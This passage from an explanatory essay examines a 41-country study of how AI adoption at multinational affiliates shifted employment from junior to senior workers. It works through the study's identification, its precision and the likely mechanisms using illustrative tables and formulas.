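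Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms moved technical hiring to India, their main offshore center for engineering. If anything, hiring slowed a little more there than at home. This counts against the idea that AI encourages companies to send junior programming work abroad, but it doesn't rule out companies bringing that work home. That would also slow hiring more in India, and it would make junior employment fall more at foreign affiliates than across the group. Still, relocating junior work can't explain most of the 41-country result. Relocation could explain most of it only if parent companies were sending senior jobs to their foreign offices, and it is less obvious why that would coincide with AI adoption.

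Adopters could also distort the comparison by hiring from the controls. If an adopter and a control each have 100 senior workers and the adopter hires three of the control's, senior employment rises by 3% at the adopter and falls by 3% at the control. The gap of about 6% is close to the study's 6.7%, even though the total number of senior jobs has not changed. Most of an office's new recruits probably come from companies outside the study, so the actual distortion would be much smaller.

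The same thing can happen through customers. Raymond and Dillon warn that an adopting firm may expand by taking business from its competitors, in which case its employment gains don't add up to a gain for the economy. Choosing very similar controls makes both problems worse, because companies in the same city and industry compete for the same workers and contracts. A researcher could repeat the analysis with controls in a neighboring country or a related industry. These would be less similar, but if the estimate barely changed, competition between adopters and controls would be unlikely to explain it.

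### Which companies the estimate describes

An instrument measures the effect only for those whose behavior it changes, whom economists call compliers. In the invented example, they are the 30% of affiliates that use AI because the parent adopted it. The estimate does not cover the 20% that would have used AI anyway. Those affiliates may have had better ideas about how to use it, and AI may have changed their staffing more. An affiliate that receives a chatbot because headquarters bought one for everybody might hardly use it for months.

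The estimate also leaves out headquarters. Many multinationals keep much of their research and strategy work in their home country, while a foreign office may mainly sell and support products designed elsewhere. AI could replace more junior work in one kind of office than the other. Including 41 countries doesn't solve this, because a foreign-owned office in São Paulo isn't a typical Brazilian employer.

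Small independent firms differ even more from the firms in the sample. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found a shortfall in employment only among small firms that adopted AI. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a finding of modest growth in total employment at multinationals could be correct and still be a poor guide to what happens when a 30-person accounting firm adopts AI.

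## How to read the headline numbers

The three headline figures are a 6.7% rise in senior employment, a 3% fall in junior employment and a 1.9-point fall in the junior share. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the fall in the junior share as relative to control affiliates, and the two employment figures most likely come from the same comparison. The figures are therefore almost certainly not before-and-after counts of people at companies that adopted AI.

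"Down 3%" is a fall relative to the control affiliates, so the adopters' affiliates may still have more juniors than before. If junior employment at the control affiliates grew by 5%, the adopters' affiliates would have 1.9% more juniors (1.05 × 0.97 = 1.019), and AI would only have slowed the growth of junior jobs. If junior employment at the control affiliates fell by 4%, the adopters' affiliates would have lost almost 7% of their juniors, and AI would account for less than half of that loss.

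The same caution applies to senior workers. In the October 2025 version of their American study, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reported that senior employment at AI adopters "continued to rise". In the May 2026 version, they reported that senior employment trends stayed largely unchanged after adoption. Both can be true if senior employment kept rising at its earlier pace.

### What "over five years" refers to

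The Bloomberg story in Business Standard reports that senior employment rose by 6.7% "over five years". That matches the sample period, January 2021 to March 2026, but AI could hardly have been affecting these companies for that long. ChatGPT came out three years and four months before the data end, and many companies adopted generative AI well after that. Dividing 6.7 by five to get a yearly rate would be a mistake.

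The abstract doesn't state how long after adoption the effects apply. Researchers often average an event study's quarterly estimates, which can hide whether the effect is still growing. Suppose senior employment is 1% higher in the first quarter after adoption, 2% higher in the second, and so on for three years. The average over those 12 quarters is 6.5%, but the latest figure is 12% and still rising. An immediate jump of 6.5% followed by no further change would have the same average.

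Two other studies give some reason to expect the effect to grow gradually. Bonin and colleagues found a shortfall at Danish adopters of 6% after two years, which reached 11% in late 2025. The gap for young American workers has also widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it. If the 41-country effect builds up similarly, the headline figures understate what a company should expect after several years of using AI.

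The estimates for the longest periods after adoption would come from fewer companies. A parent company that adopted AI in early 2023 can contribute about three years of data, while one that adopted in late 2025 can contribute only a few months. Any findings about the third year therefore depend entirely on early adopters, which may not be typical.

### Why the junior share fell

Suppose an affiliate starts with 29 junior and 71 senior workers. This mix is an assumption, since the abstract doesn't report the real one. The table applies the two employment changes together and then one at a time.

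| | Juniors | Seniors | Total | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting staff (assumed) | 29 | 71 | 100 | 29.0% |
| Juniors −3%, seniors +6.7% | 28.1 | 75.8 | 103.9 | 27.1% |
| Seniors +6.7% only | 29 | 75.8 | 104.8 | 27.7% |
| Juniors −3% only | 28.1 | 71 | 99.1 | 28.4% |

Senior growth and the junior decline together lower the junior share by 1.9 points, which matches the study. Senior growth alone would lower it by 1.3 points and the junior decline alone by 0.6, so senior growth accounts for about two-thirds of the fall. The imbalance is greater in headcount, as the affiliate gains nearly five seniors and loses less than one junior.

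For small changes, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

$$\Delta s \approx s(1-s)(g_J - g_S)$$

Here $s$ is the starting junior share, and $g_J$ and $g_S$ are the percentage changes in junior and senior employment. Because $s(1-s)$ multiplies both changes, the starting mix affects the size of the fall in the junior share but hardly affects the proportion due to each group. Senior growth accounts for 6.7 out of 9.7, or 69%, of the fall whether juniors are a tenth of the staff or half. This agrees with the study's statement that the decline comes mainly from senior growth.

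A starting junior share of about 29% is a reasonable guess. If junior employment falls by 3% and senior employment rises by 6.7%, the junior share drops by 1.9 points only if it starts at about 29% or about 73%. Total employment would grow by 3.9% in the first case but shrink by about 0.4% in the second, and a decline is hard to reconcile with the study's evidence of modest growth.

The lower figure also makes title inflation a less likely explanation, because retitling could reproduce the headline numbers only where juniors far outnumber seniors. This check is rough because the published figures are averages over affiliates of different sizes and staff mixes, so they may not add up the way a single office's numbers would.

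### How precise the estimates are

Neither the abstract nor Bloomberg's story gives the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically miss the true value by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and economists usually consider an effect clearly different from zero if that interval excludes zero.

The rise in senior employment would differ clearly from zero if its standard error were below about 3.4 percentage points. The fall in junior employment would need a standard error below about 1.5 points. If both standard errors were two points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 2.8% rise to a 10.6% rise for seniors, and from a 6.9% fall to a 0.9% rise for juniors. The study would then provide good evidence that AI adoption increases senior employment, but only weak evidence that it reduces junior employment.

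Without the standard errors, we can only judge how certain the estimates are from the authors' wording. They call the evidence for overall growth "suggestive", a word economists tend to use when the confidence interval includes zero or only just excludes it. They don't use that label for their finding that the junior share fell mainly because of growth in senior employment. It is less clear how strong the evidence is for a fall in junior employment. Bloomberg quotes the authors as calling AI "labor saving for junior workers", which is fairly firm, but the abstract mentions the junior decline only as the smaller part of the explanation. It would be unwise to rely on the 3% without seeing its confidence interval.

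A study can estimate a change in the junior share quite precisely even when its estimate of total employment is too noisy to show whether the workforce grew, although both come from the same staff counts. Offices grow and shrink for many reasons unrelated to AI. For example, an affiliate that wins a big contract may increase its junior and senior staff by 20% each. That adds a lot of noise to the estimates of junior, senior and total employment, but leaves the junior share unchanged.

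The junior share also has a drawback, because very different changes can produce nearly the same fall in it. All three rows below start from the assumed 29 juniors and 71 seniors, but only the first uses the study's figures.

| Junior employment | Senior employment | Total employment | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | +6.7% | +3.9% | −1.9 points |
| No change | +9.7% | +6.9% | −1.9 points |
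| −9.7% | No change | −2.8% | −2.1 points |

In the second row, no junior workers lose their jobs to AI, while in the third, AI eliminates almost one junior job in ten. A clear fall in the junior share is good evidence that senior employment grew faster than junior employment. The evidence against the third row comes from the separate estimate for seniors, and choosing between the first two rows requires the estimate for juniors.

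### Hiring, promotion and departures

Economists call employment a stock, a quantity measured at one moment, such as the number of juniors on staff on 31 March. Hires, promotions and departures are flows, which change the stock over time.

The headline figures describe changes in the number of junior and senior employees, which very different patterns of hiring, promotion and departures could produce. For an affiliate with 290 juniors and 710 seniors, the same assumed mix as before, the study's percentages translate into about 9 fewer juniors and 48 more seniors than without AI. The table shows three ways this could happen.

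| Difference from a similar affiliate without AI | More outside hiring | More promotion | Fewer senior departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors hired | −9 | +39 | −9 |
| Juniors promoted | 0 | +48 | 0 |
| Seniors hired | +48 | 0 | 0 |
| Seniors leaving | 0 | 0 | −48 |
| **Juniors on staff** | **−9** | **−9** | **−9** |
| **Seniors on staff** | **+48** | **+48** | **+48** |

In the promotion column, the affiliate hires more beginners than it would have without AI and promotes them faster. Junior employment still falls by 3% because promotions remove more juniors than the extra hiring adds. A first-time job seeker would much prefer this affiliate to one that fills its senior posts from outside, even though both end up with the same staff numbers.

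The abstract reports employment without separating internal promotion from outside hiring. King's College London summarizes the result as more people "being recruited to senior roles at the expense of juniors", which sounds like outside hiring. But a university news summary may use "recruited" for any increase in senior staff, so this is thin evidence. If the employment records follow people from job to job, the researchers could probably settle the matter by checking how many new seniors had just held a junior post at the same company.

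Studies that separate hiring, departures and promotions suggest that junior numbers fall mainly because companies hire fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that slower hiring, rather than departures or promotions, explained most of the junior decline at American companies that adopted AI. After early 2023, these companies hired on average five fewer juniors per quarter than non-adopters. This is some evidence against promotions as the explanation for the shift from junior to senior jobs. However, the latest version of their paper finds little change in the trend for seniors, so it can't show where a rise in senior employment would come from.

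The 19% gap in the payroll study of young Americans also came from reduced hiring rather than widespread layoffs, according to IBTimes UK's *AI May Be Hitting Young Workers First as Employment Gap Widens to 19%* (2026). The Danish shortfall came from reduced hiring too.

A company may hire less because it can't find suitable candidates rather than because it wants fewer workers. Raymond and Dillon could check for this in their study of GitHub Copilot, and found that adoption had no effect on how long vacancies stayed open. If firms had been struggling to fill technical jobs, vacancies would probably have stayed open longer. Copilot also had no effect on how many employees left.

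Another possible cause is that people stay in their jobs longer, which leaves fewer posts to fill. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations had fallen too, and total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. A count of total staff would therefore have shown almost none of the fall in young people's hiring.

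A small fall in junior employment can require a much larger fall in junior hiring. Suppose 58 of the 290 juniors, or one in five, leave or get promoted each year, and the affiliate normally replaces them all. To end up with nine fewer juniors after one year, it has to cut hiring from 58 people to 49, or about 16%. Spread over two years, the cut is about 8% a year. If the 3% fall in the 41-country study came entirely from reduced hiring, people applying for junior jobs at these affiliates would have seen openings fall by considerably more than 3%.

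## Why AI could reduce demand for juniors and raise it for seniors

A company may want fewer juniors because its business is shrinking, or because it has less of the work that juniors usually do. The model by Chandar and Klein Teeselink separates these causes by adding a company-wide productivity effect to the change in each group's task content. The simplest equations that fit this description are

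$$g_J = p + c_J \qquad\qquad g_S = p + c_S$$

Here $g_J$ and $g_S$ are the percentage changes in junior and senior employment, $p$ is the productivity effect, and $c_J$ and $c_S$ are the changes due to task content. The paper's own equations may be more detailed.

The idea goes back to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks that companies assign to either people or machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarizes their 2018 framework, in which automation reduces demand for labor when machines take over tasks and raises it when it increases output and creates new tasks that people do better. Either effect can be larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo later estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, so in that case the reduction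 in demand was larger.

A company's budget shows why the two parts add up. Suppose a company spends €10 million a year, with 20% going to juniors and 50% to seniors, and pay rates stay the same. After adopting AI, it wins more business and its budget grows by 2%. AI also takes over some junior tasks and creates some senior ones, so the juniors' share of the budget drops to 19% and the seniors' rises to 52.3%. Spending on juniors falls from €2 million to €1.94 million, or about 3%, because the company's growth partly offsets the 5% drop in their share. Spending on seniors rises from €5 million to €5.33 million, or 6.7%, because the budget and their share of it both grew.

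### What the estimates reveal about each part

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the productivity effect:

$$g_S - g_J = c_S - c_J = 6.7 - (-3) = 9.7$$

Task content therefore moved 9.7 percentage points in favor of seniors, whatever the productivity effect was. But the two employment figures aren't enough to work out how much of this is a gain for seniors and how much is a loss for juniors, because they give only two equations for three unknowns.

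| Productivity effect | Change due to senior task content | Change due to junior task content |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +9.7 | 0 |
| 0 | +6.7 | −3 |
| +2 | +4.7 | −5 |
| +6.7 | 0 | −9.7 |

In the top row, AI takes no work away from juniors, and the company needs less labor of every kind. In the bottom row, the company employs more seniors only because it grows, and their tasks don't change. The top row is hard to reconcile with the evidence that total employment grew modestly. If the headline estimates are right, juniors therefore probably lost some of their tasks, and that loss must have been larger the more the adopting companies expanded.

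The calculation assumes that growth raises demand for juniors and seniors by the same percentage, which won't always be true. A consultancy that opens a branch may need a manager and several experienced advisers before it needs any trainees. Some of the 9.7 points would then reflect how companies grow, and the model would wrongly attribute them to AI changing people's tasks.

Estimating the productivity effect requires a further assumption, which the abstract doesn't specify. One possibility is to look at workers whose tasks AI doesn't change. If warehouse workers are such a group, and adopters' warehouse staff grow by 2% relative to the controls, the estimated productivity effect is 2%. But adopters may be expanding their warehouses for an unrelated reason. If the true effect were zero, the researcher would overstate the juniors' loss of task content by two percentage points and understate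 the seniors' gain by the same amount.

One could also assume that gains and losses of task content cancel out across the staff. With the earlier examples' mix of 29 juniors and 71 seniors, the productivity effect would then equal total employment growth, 3.9%, and the change due to task content would be +2.8 percentage points for seniors and −6.9 for juniors. But this assumption rules out any net loss of work to AI, which is hard to defend for a technology that companies buy to do tasks people used to do.

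When AI lowers a company's costs, its demand for labor may rise or fall, depending on how much more customers buy. If AI cuts a translation agency's costs and prices by 2% and customers buy 6% more, the agency's budget grows by about 4%. If they buy only 1% more, its budget and its demand for workers of every kind shrink by about 1%.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink tentatively report modest productivity gains, which would be consistent with what executives say. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three.

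The size of the productivity effect strongly affects how to interpret the 6.7% rise in senior employment. If the effect is only one or two points, company growth explains less than a third of the rise, and most of it must come from companies giving seniors more to do. That explanation would be more surprising than successful companies hiring more people, and it depends on the least certain number in the study.

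### Which occupations gained

The same subtraction works between occupations. Suppose that senior employment at adopters rises by 9% in occupations with high AI exposure and by 4% in the rest. The productivity effect is the same in both, so the five-point gap must come from task content. (These numbers are invented.)

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* finds that senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations. Its point estimates show the opposite shift among juniors, but the data are probably also compatible with no shift. In American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers in exposed occupations had no employment gap comparable to the one for young workers. That suggests AI hasn't hurt experienced workers much, but it doesn't show that demand for them has grown.

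Computer and mathematical roles, which are among the most exposed to AI, grew by 0.8 percentage points at adopters, and their mix also shifted toward seniors, according to the Bloomberg story in Business Standard. The figure is in percentage points, so it most likely refers to these roles' share of all staff. If so, the number of people in them could have grown by much more than 0.8%. For example, if an affiliate's workforce grew by 3.9% and these roles rose from 10% to 10.8% of staff, it would have about 12% more people in them. If they rose from 40% to 40.8%, it would have about 6% more.

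Part of this increase may come from setting up AI rather than from how AI changes existing work. A company that adopts AI often needs engineers to install it and connect it to its systems, and those engineers hold computer roles. However, Raymond and Dillon found no such growth in technical staff after firms adopted GitHub Copilot.

Hampole and colleagues offer an explanation for why senior employment would grow in the occupations where AI can do the most, based on a measure of individual tasks' exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023. In their model, high average exposure across an occupation's tasks lowers a firm's demand for that occupation. The loss is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can spend the time they save on their other tasks.

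If AI can do three of a job's ten equally important tasks completely and can't help with the other seven, the job's average exposure is 30%. The average is also 30% if AI can do 30% of every task. In the first case, a tax adviser can hand over data entry, filing and standard letters and spend more time advising clients, which may make the adviser more valuable. In the second, a worker has no unaffected task to move to. If senior jobs tend to resemble the first case and junior jobs the second, AI could raise demand for seniors and lower it for juniors within the same occupation. Applying this idea to seniority is only a conjecture, and most of the AI that Hampole and colleagues studied was older than ChatGPT.

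Klein Teeselink's earlier work with Carey on job advertisements also led him to look beyond average exposure. King's College London reported that two jobs equally exposed to AI can have entirely different outcomes, depending on which parts of each job AI can do.

Hampole and colleagues also include a version of the productivity effect, in which a more productive firm may want more workers overall. In their data, this added demand roughly offset the jobs lost in exposed occupations, so total headcount changed little.

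### Why "labor expanding" is not "labor-augmenting"

In a sentence quoted by Bloomberg, Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe AI as "labor saving" for juniors and "labor expanding" for seniors. They limit the claim to workers "in exposed occupations". AI is labor saving for a group if companies want fewer of its members after adopting AI, and labor expanding if they want more.

"Labor-augmenting" is an older textbook term that describes what a technology does to a worker's output. Economists write it as

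$$Y = F(K, A L)$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is equipment such as machines and software, $L$ is the number of workers and $A$ is how much each worker gets done. If $A$ rises by 25%, 100 workers can do what 125 did before.

Under this equation, the company could want more workers or fewer, depending on how much work it needs. If the amount stays the same, it needs only 80 people, and the technology is labor saving. If lower prices bring in so many customers that it needs 40% more work, it needs 112 people, and the same technology is labor expanding. A reader therefore can't tell from news reports that AI "augments" a group of workers whether employers will want more of them.

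### Why a tool that helps novices could cost them jobs

Experiments often find that AI helps the least experienced workers most. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that access to ChatGPT helped people write faster and better, especially weaker writers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14% on average, and novices gained the most. Employers might be expected to hire more novices as a result, since they get more work from them for the same pay.

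In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) built a model to reconcile these experiments with falling junior employment. Researchers in an experiment give everyone the same task and measure how well they do it. But juniors and seniors at a company do different tasks, and the company can reassign a task or stop using people for it.

The study's model arranges a company's tasks from simplest to most complex, with juniors doing everything below a certain point and seniors everything above it. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely, which removes work only from juniors. It also speeds up the remaining tasks, for juniors at least as much as for seniors. The company may then need fewer juniors for each task they keep, but it may also give them some of the easier senior tasks, because they have become better value.

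Suppose a company has 100 juniors and needs the same amount of each task done as before. AI takes over the work of 10 of them and makes the rest 14% more productive, so 79 can do the work that 90 did. If juniors also take over senior work that requires five juniors, the company needs 84, which is 16% fewer than before even though each one is more productive.

The result changes if the company can vary its mix of tasks. For the tasks that juniors keep, Hosseini and Lichtinger derive the following ratio of juniors needed after adoption to juniors needed before:

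$$\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\sigma} (1+\delta_J)^{\sigma-1}$$

$P$ is the company's cost of producing one unit of output, and $\delta_J$ is the juniors' productivity gain. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily the company can replace one task with another. It is zero for a company that needs tasks in fixed proportions, such as an audit firm that must complete the same checks for every client. The table uses a productivity gain of 14% and a hypothetical 3% fall in unit costs.

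| Elasticity of substitution | Ratio | Change in juniors needed for the tasks they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88 | −12% |
| 1 | 0.97 | −3% |
| 2 | 0.97² × 1.14 = 1.07 | +7% |

AI that helps juniors more than seniors can therefore either raise or lower demand for juniors. It lowers demand when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, unless juniors take over enough senior work to offset the drop.

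Hosseini and Lichtinger call the change in this table a "productivity effect", a term Chandar and Klein Teeselink use differently in the 41-country study. Hosseini and Lichtinger's effect usually reduces demand for labor because it holds the company's output fixed, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink's usually raises demand because it includes the company's growth.

This model holds output fixed, so it explains the fall in junior employment much better than the rise in senior employment. In the model, AI takes no tasks from seniors, but juniors may take some, and seniors also need less time for the tasks they keep. Demand for seniors stays flat or falls unless tasks are easy to substitute. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that an expanding company could still hire more seniors. But if the productivity gains in the 41-country study really are modest, expansion can't explain most of the 6.7%,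 and seniors must also be taking on additional work.

### Evidence on the explanations

There is reasonably good evidence that AI is taking over simple tasks that juniors used to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched American job postings to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, AI-exposed tasks became less common in junior postings from firms that adopted AI, but not in those firms' senior postings. In their model, juniors benefit only if senior tasks move into junior jobs. They found little sign of this, so the benefit seems to be small.

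Employment data show a similar pattern. In the November 2025 version of the American payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the person doing it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* summarizes results from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that demand fell in occupations prone to automation and rose in those where AI mainly assists. If companies were cutting juniors mostly because assisted workers get more done, employment should have fallen in both kinds of occupation.

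Rost and Stephany (2026) test the same idea more directly in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, which reports an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers were asked to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some, chosen at random, read that the work consisted of standardized entry-level tasks, while the others read that it was entry-level work requiring judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Both groups were considering an entry-level hire, so the difference must come from the tasks rather than the worker's lack of experience. But the choice was hypothetical, and real hiring decisions also depend on budgets and on who applies.

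There is less evidence that AI makes experienced people's judgment more valuable. The idea is plausible because someone has to notice when a chatbot's contract summary omits an important clause, and a lawyer with 15 years of experience is more likely to notice than a trainee. A senior who used to supervise three juniors might now supervise AI instead. Consistent with this, Raymond and Dillon found that the slowdown in hiring after firms adopted GitHub Copilot was concentrated in the junior technical roles with the most coding, while demand shifted toward experienced workers and toward roles that combine some coding with broader design work.

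A trial in Kenya suggests why judgment could matter more outside the laboratory. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, describes a study by Otis and colleagues (2023) of 640 small-business owners, some of whom received an AI business adviser through WhatsApp and had to decide for themselves what to ask it. The average effect was zero, but revenue rose by more than 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well, while the weaker performers did about 8% worse. In the experiments where novices benefited most, people were given a well-defined task that AI could handle. Much senior work is deciding which tasks are worth doing, so those experiments may miss the situations in which experience helps most.

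Other results give less reason to expect growth in senior jobs. The managers in Rost and Stephany's experiment rated human oversight as only slightly more important when the work was complex, by 0.15 points out of five. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced workers would increase. Half of the firms had 38 employees or fewer, so they may not represent multinationals well.

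New tasks don't necessarily create jobs either. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that AI-related tasks were widespread in Danish workplaces and that employers were reorganizing work around chatbots. But they ruled out effects of more than 2% on workers' earnings and recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

Differences in who uses AI could also help resolve the puzzle about novices. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, another essay on Imas's Substack, argues that people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or experienced. If so, novices would gain most in experiments that give everyone the tool, but experienced workers would get most of the benefits in ordinary workplaces because more of them use it.

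Some junior jobs may be changing rather than disappearing. Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation" and cite Westby and colleagues (2026), who found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior vacancies required more experience and stronger problem-solving skills. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue more broadly that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. For example, if AI takes over the easy half of a junior analyst's job, the other half may require someone with three years' experience. The employer might then advertise it as a mid-level role, and a study that sorts jobs by seniority would count one fewer junior job and one more senior job.

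Training gives companies another reason to cut back on juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that juniors' routine work in effect compensates firms for training them. A law firm may accept that a trainee takes up a partner's time because the trainee also reviews hundreds of documents. Once AI reviews the documents, the firm gets less in return for the partner's time.

Companies may also be cutting junior jobs because of what they expect AI to do, as Klein Teeselink suggested about British firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger think this could explain why junior employment began to fall so soon after ChatGPT's release, but they couldn't test it directly. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model would probably count such cuts as a loss of junior task content, even if AI hadn't yet taken over any tasks. If companies have overestimated how soon AI can do the work, some of those jobs could come back.

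## How the effect differs between countries

If AI takes over simple tasks that juniors used to do, its effect should vary between countries. Where starting salaries are high, an office saves more by giving these tasks to software, but an office that keeps most of its records on paper may gain little from AI. An average over 41 countries can hide these differences, and could even hide a group of countries where nothing changed.

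The Bloomberg story in Business Standard reports that companies moved away from lower-level staff in "numerous" countries and gives Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK as examples. The story also quotes the study's finding that "junior employment losses run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* gives the number of countries but doesn't list them. Neither source gives an estimate for any single country or mentions exceptions.

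Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK have very different economies, so a similar shift in all three makes it less likely that one unusual labor market explains the average. But they are only three of the 41 countries, and a reporter looking for examples would naturally choose countries with a decline.

The quoted sentence is about junior employment, not the junior share. Suppose that two countries' affiliates each start with 29 juniors and 71 seniors, and that AI adoption has these effects:

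| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Junior employment | −4% | −2% |
| Senior employment | +5% | +8% |
| Junior share | −1.8 points | −2.0 points |

The richer country loses more junior jobs, but the junior share of employment falls further in the poorer one because senior employment grows faster there. The finding about richer economies therefore doesn't show where the shift from junior to senior jobs is largest.

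Differences in the starting mix of junior and senior staff would also distort a ranking of countries by change in junior share. The study's headline changes in employment would lower the junior share by 1.2 percentage points at an office where 15% of the staff are junior and by 2.4 points at one where half are.

### How to read 41 separate estimates

A country's estimate uses only the affiliates in that country, so it is much less precise than the average. Suppose the true effect on the junior share is −1.9 points in all 41 countries and each country's estimate has a standard error of two points. About seven countries would show a rise by chance, and only about six would show a fall clearly different from zero. The lowest estimate would typically be around −6 points and the highest around +2.5, so a map of the results would seem to show large national differences when there are none.

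The overall finding could still be very reliable. The average of 41 such estimates has a standard error of only 0.3 points if their errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated, because one multinational can have offices in 20 of the countries. If it freezes graduate recruitment worldwide, all 20 estimates move in the same direction.

The number of countries that show a decline matters more than which ones do. If AI had no effect anywhere, about 20 of the 41 would still show a decline by chance. Declines in 34 would be very unlikely by chance, with odds of less than one in 10,000 if the errors were independent. "Numerous" could describe either count, so the word doesn't show whether there were more declines than chance would produce.

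Looking only at countries with clear falls would also overstate the effect. In the example, the estimates for those six or so countries would average about −5 points, more than twice the true effect, because an imprecise estimate can pass the test only if chance has made it large. Reports about the hardest-hit country are likely to exaggerate for the same reason.

Researchers can estimate how much of the spread between countries is real by subtracting the part that chance would produce:

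$$\tau^2 \approx V - \overline{SE^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the 41 estimates, $\overline{SE^2}$ is the average of their squared standard errors, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and standard errors of 2 points, $\tau^2$ would be 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, and $\tau$ would be 1.5 points. Real differences would then make up 36% of the variance (2.25 ÷ 6.25). For a country with an estimate of −6 points, the best guess of the true effect would be 36% as far from the average as the estimate is, or about −3.4 points.

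Researchers need to test directly whether the effect differs with national income. Suppose that junior employment falls by 4% in the richer half of the countries and by 2% in the poorer half, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The gap between the two halves is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance, even though only the fall in the richer half differs clearly from zero. These results wouldn't show that AI reduces junior employment only in rich countries.

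The link with income and digitization is probably meant as a secondary result, since the paper describes the difference as "somewhat" deeper and leaves it out of the abstract. Without the size of the difference and its standard error, the pattern is best treated as tentative.

### Why junior losses might be deeper in richer economies

Richer countries have more jobs in which AI can do part of the work. An article on eTrade for all, a development website, describes an analysis of AI exposure in 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. According to the analysis, AI will probably affect jobs more gradually in the Global South, particularly in low-income countries. AI is unlikely to affect the work of roofers, for example, but could greatly change the work of payroll clerks. King's College London's *AI and Workforce Futures* cites a British government analysis in which about 70%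 of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, a higher share than in other advanced economies.

National exposure is less relevant to a study of foreign affiliates. A country with many farm workers has low average exposure, but a foreign bank's office in its capital may employ much the same kinds of analysts as the bank's London office. If multinationals do similar work everywhere, that would help explain why the study found only a somewhat deeper loss in richer economies.

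Digital infrastructure may matter more than income. Devdiscourse's *Uneven AI adoption and persistent gender gap in global workforce* describes a study of AI use in 35 European countries. GDP per worker did not strongly predict AI use once the researchers accounted for digital infrastructure. Countries with more analytical and problem-solving jobs were better at turning exposure to AI into use.

Wider use of AI in a country doesn't automatically make the estimated effect larger. An instrumented estimate describes what happens at affiliates that adopt AI because of the instrument, whether they are 10% or 60% of the affiliates in the country. Infrastructure would increase the estimated loss of junior jobs only if it led those affiliates to do more with AI. That is plausible, since an insurer with fully digital claims files can pass far more work to a chatbot than one whose staff still scan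 paper forms.

Companies in richer economies may also have started using AI earlier. Suppose that junior employment at adopters falls by 1% a year relative to the controls in every country. A country whose affiliates have used AI for two years on average will then show a 2% fall, and one whose affiliates have used it for one year will show a 1% fall. The gap would disappear if researchers compared the two countries at the same point after adoption.

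The cost of junior labor is the simplest explanation, because software prices differ much less between countries than starting salaries do. Suppose a chatbot costs $40 a month and does 5% of a junior's work. It saves $200 a month where juniors cost $4,000 and $30 where they cost $600. A company that looked only at savings on staff would buy it in the first country but not in the second. Affiliates that receive AI under a group-wide contract don't make that calculation, so local pay matters mainly when their managers decide whether to replace a junior who leaves.

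These explanations would be difficult to tell apart with 41 countries, because high-income countries usually also have good infrastructure and high starting pay. If income and digitization had a correlation of 0.8, including both in a linear regression would make the standard error of each coefficient about two-thirds larger than if they were uncorrelated.

Klein Teeselink's study of 39 countries with Carey makes the pattern more puzzling. According to King's College London, it found that job postings fell less in countries with stronger digital infrastructure, which might suggest that juniors in digitized economies would do better.

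The two findings can both be true, because the earlier result covers job postings at all levels. Suppose that in a highly digitized country, junior postings fall by 12% while senior postings rise by 2%. In a less digitized country, junior postings fall by 9% and senior postings by 5%. If each country starts with equal numbers of junior and senior postings, the total falls by 5% in the first and 7% in the second, although juniors do worse in the first. Such a pattern would fit the idea that AI raises demand for seniors where companies are best equipped to use it. But the results may also differ because the earlier study measures exposure to AI rather than adoption.

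The 39-country study also found larger falls in job postings where employment protection laws were stricter. The researchers suggest that companies hesitate to hire someone who may be hard to dismiss when they are unsure whether AI will soon do the job. Several rich European countries have strict employment protection laws, so some of the apparent effect of income could be due to those laws. The United States is an exception, since it is very rich but dismissing workers there is comparatively easy.

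### How the data could create false differences

The study infers adoption from job advertisements, and its software may miss more generative AI use in languages with fewer training examples than English. In a study that uses an instrumental variable, undetected adoption makes the effect look larger. If the true effect on the junior share is −1.9 points everywhere, but the software detects 80% of the additional adoption in one country and 50% in another, the estimates will be −2.4 and −3.8 points.

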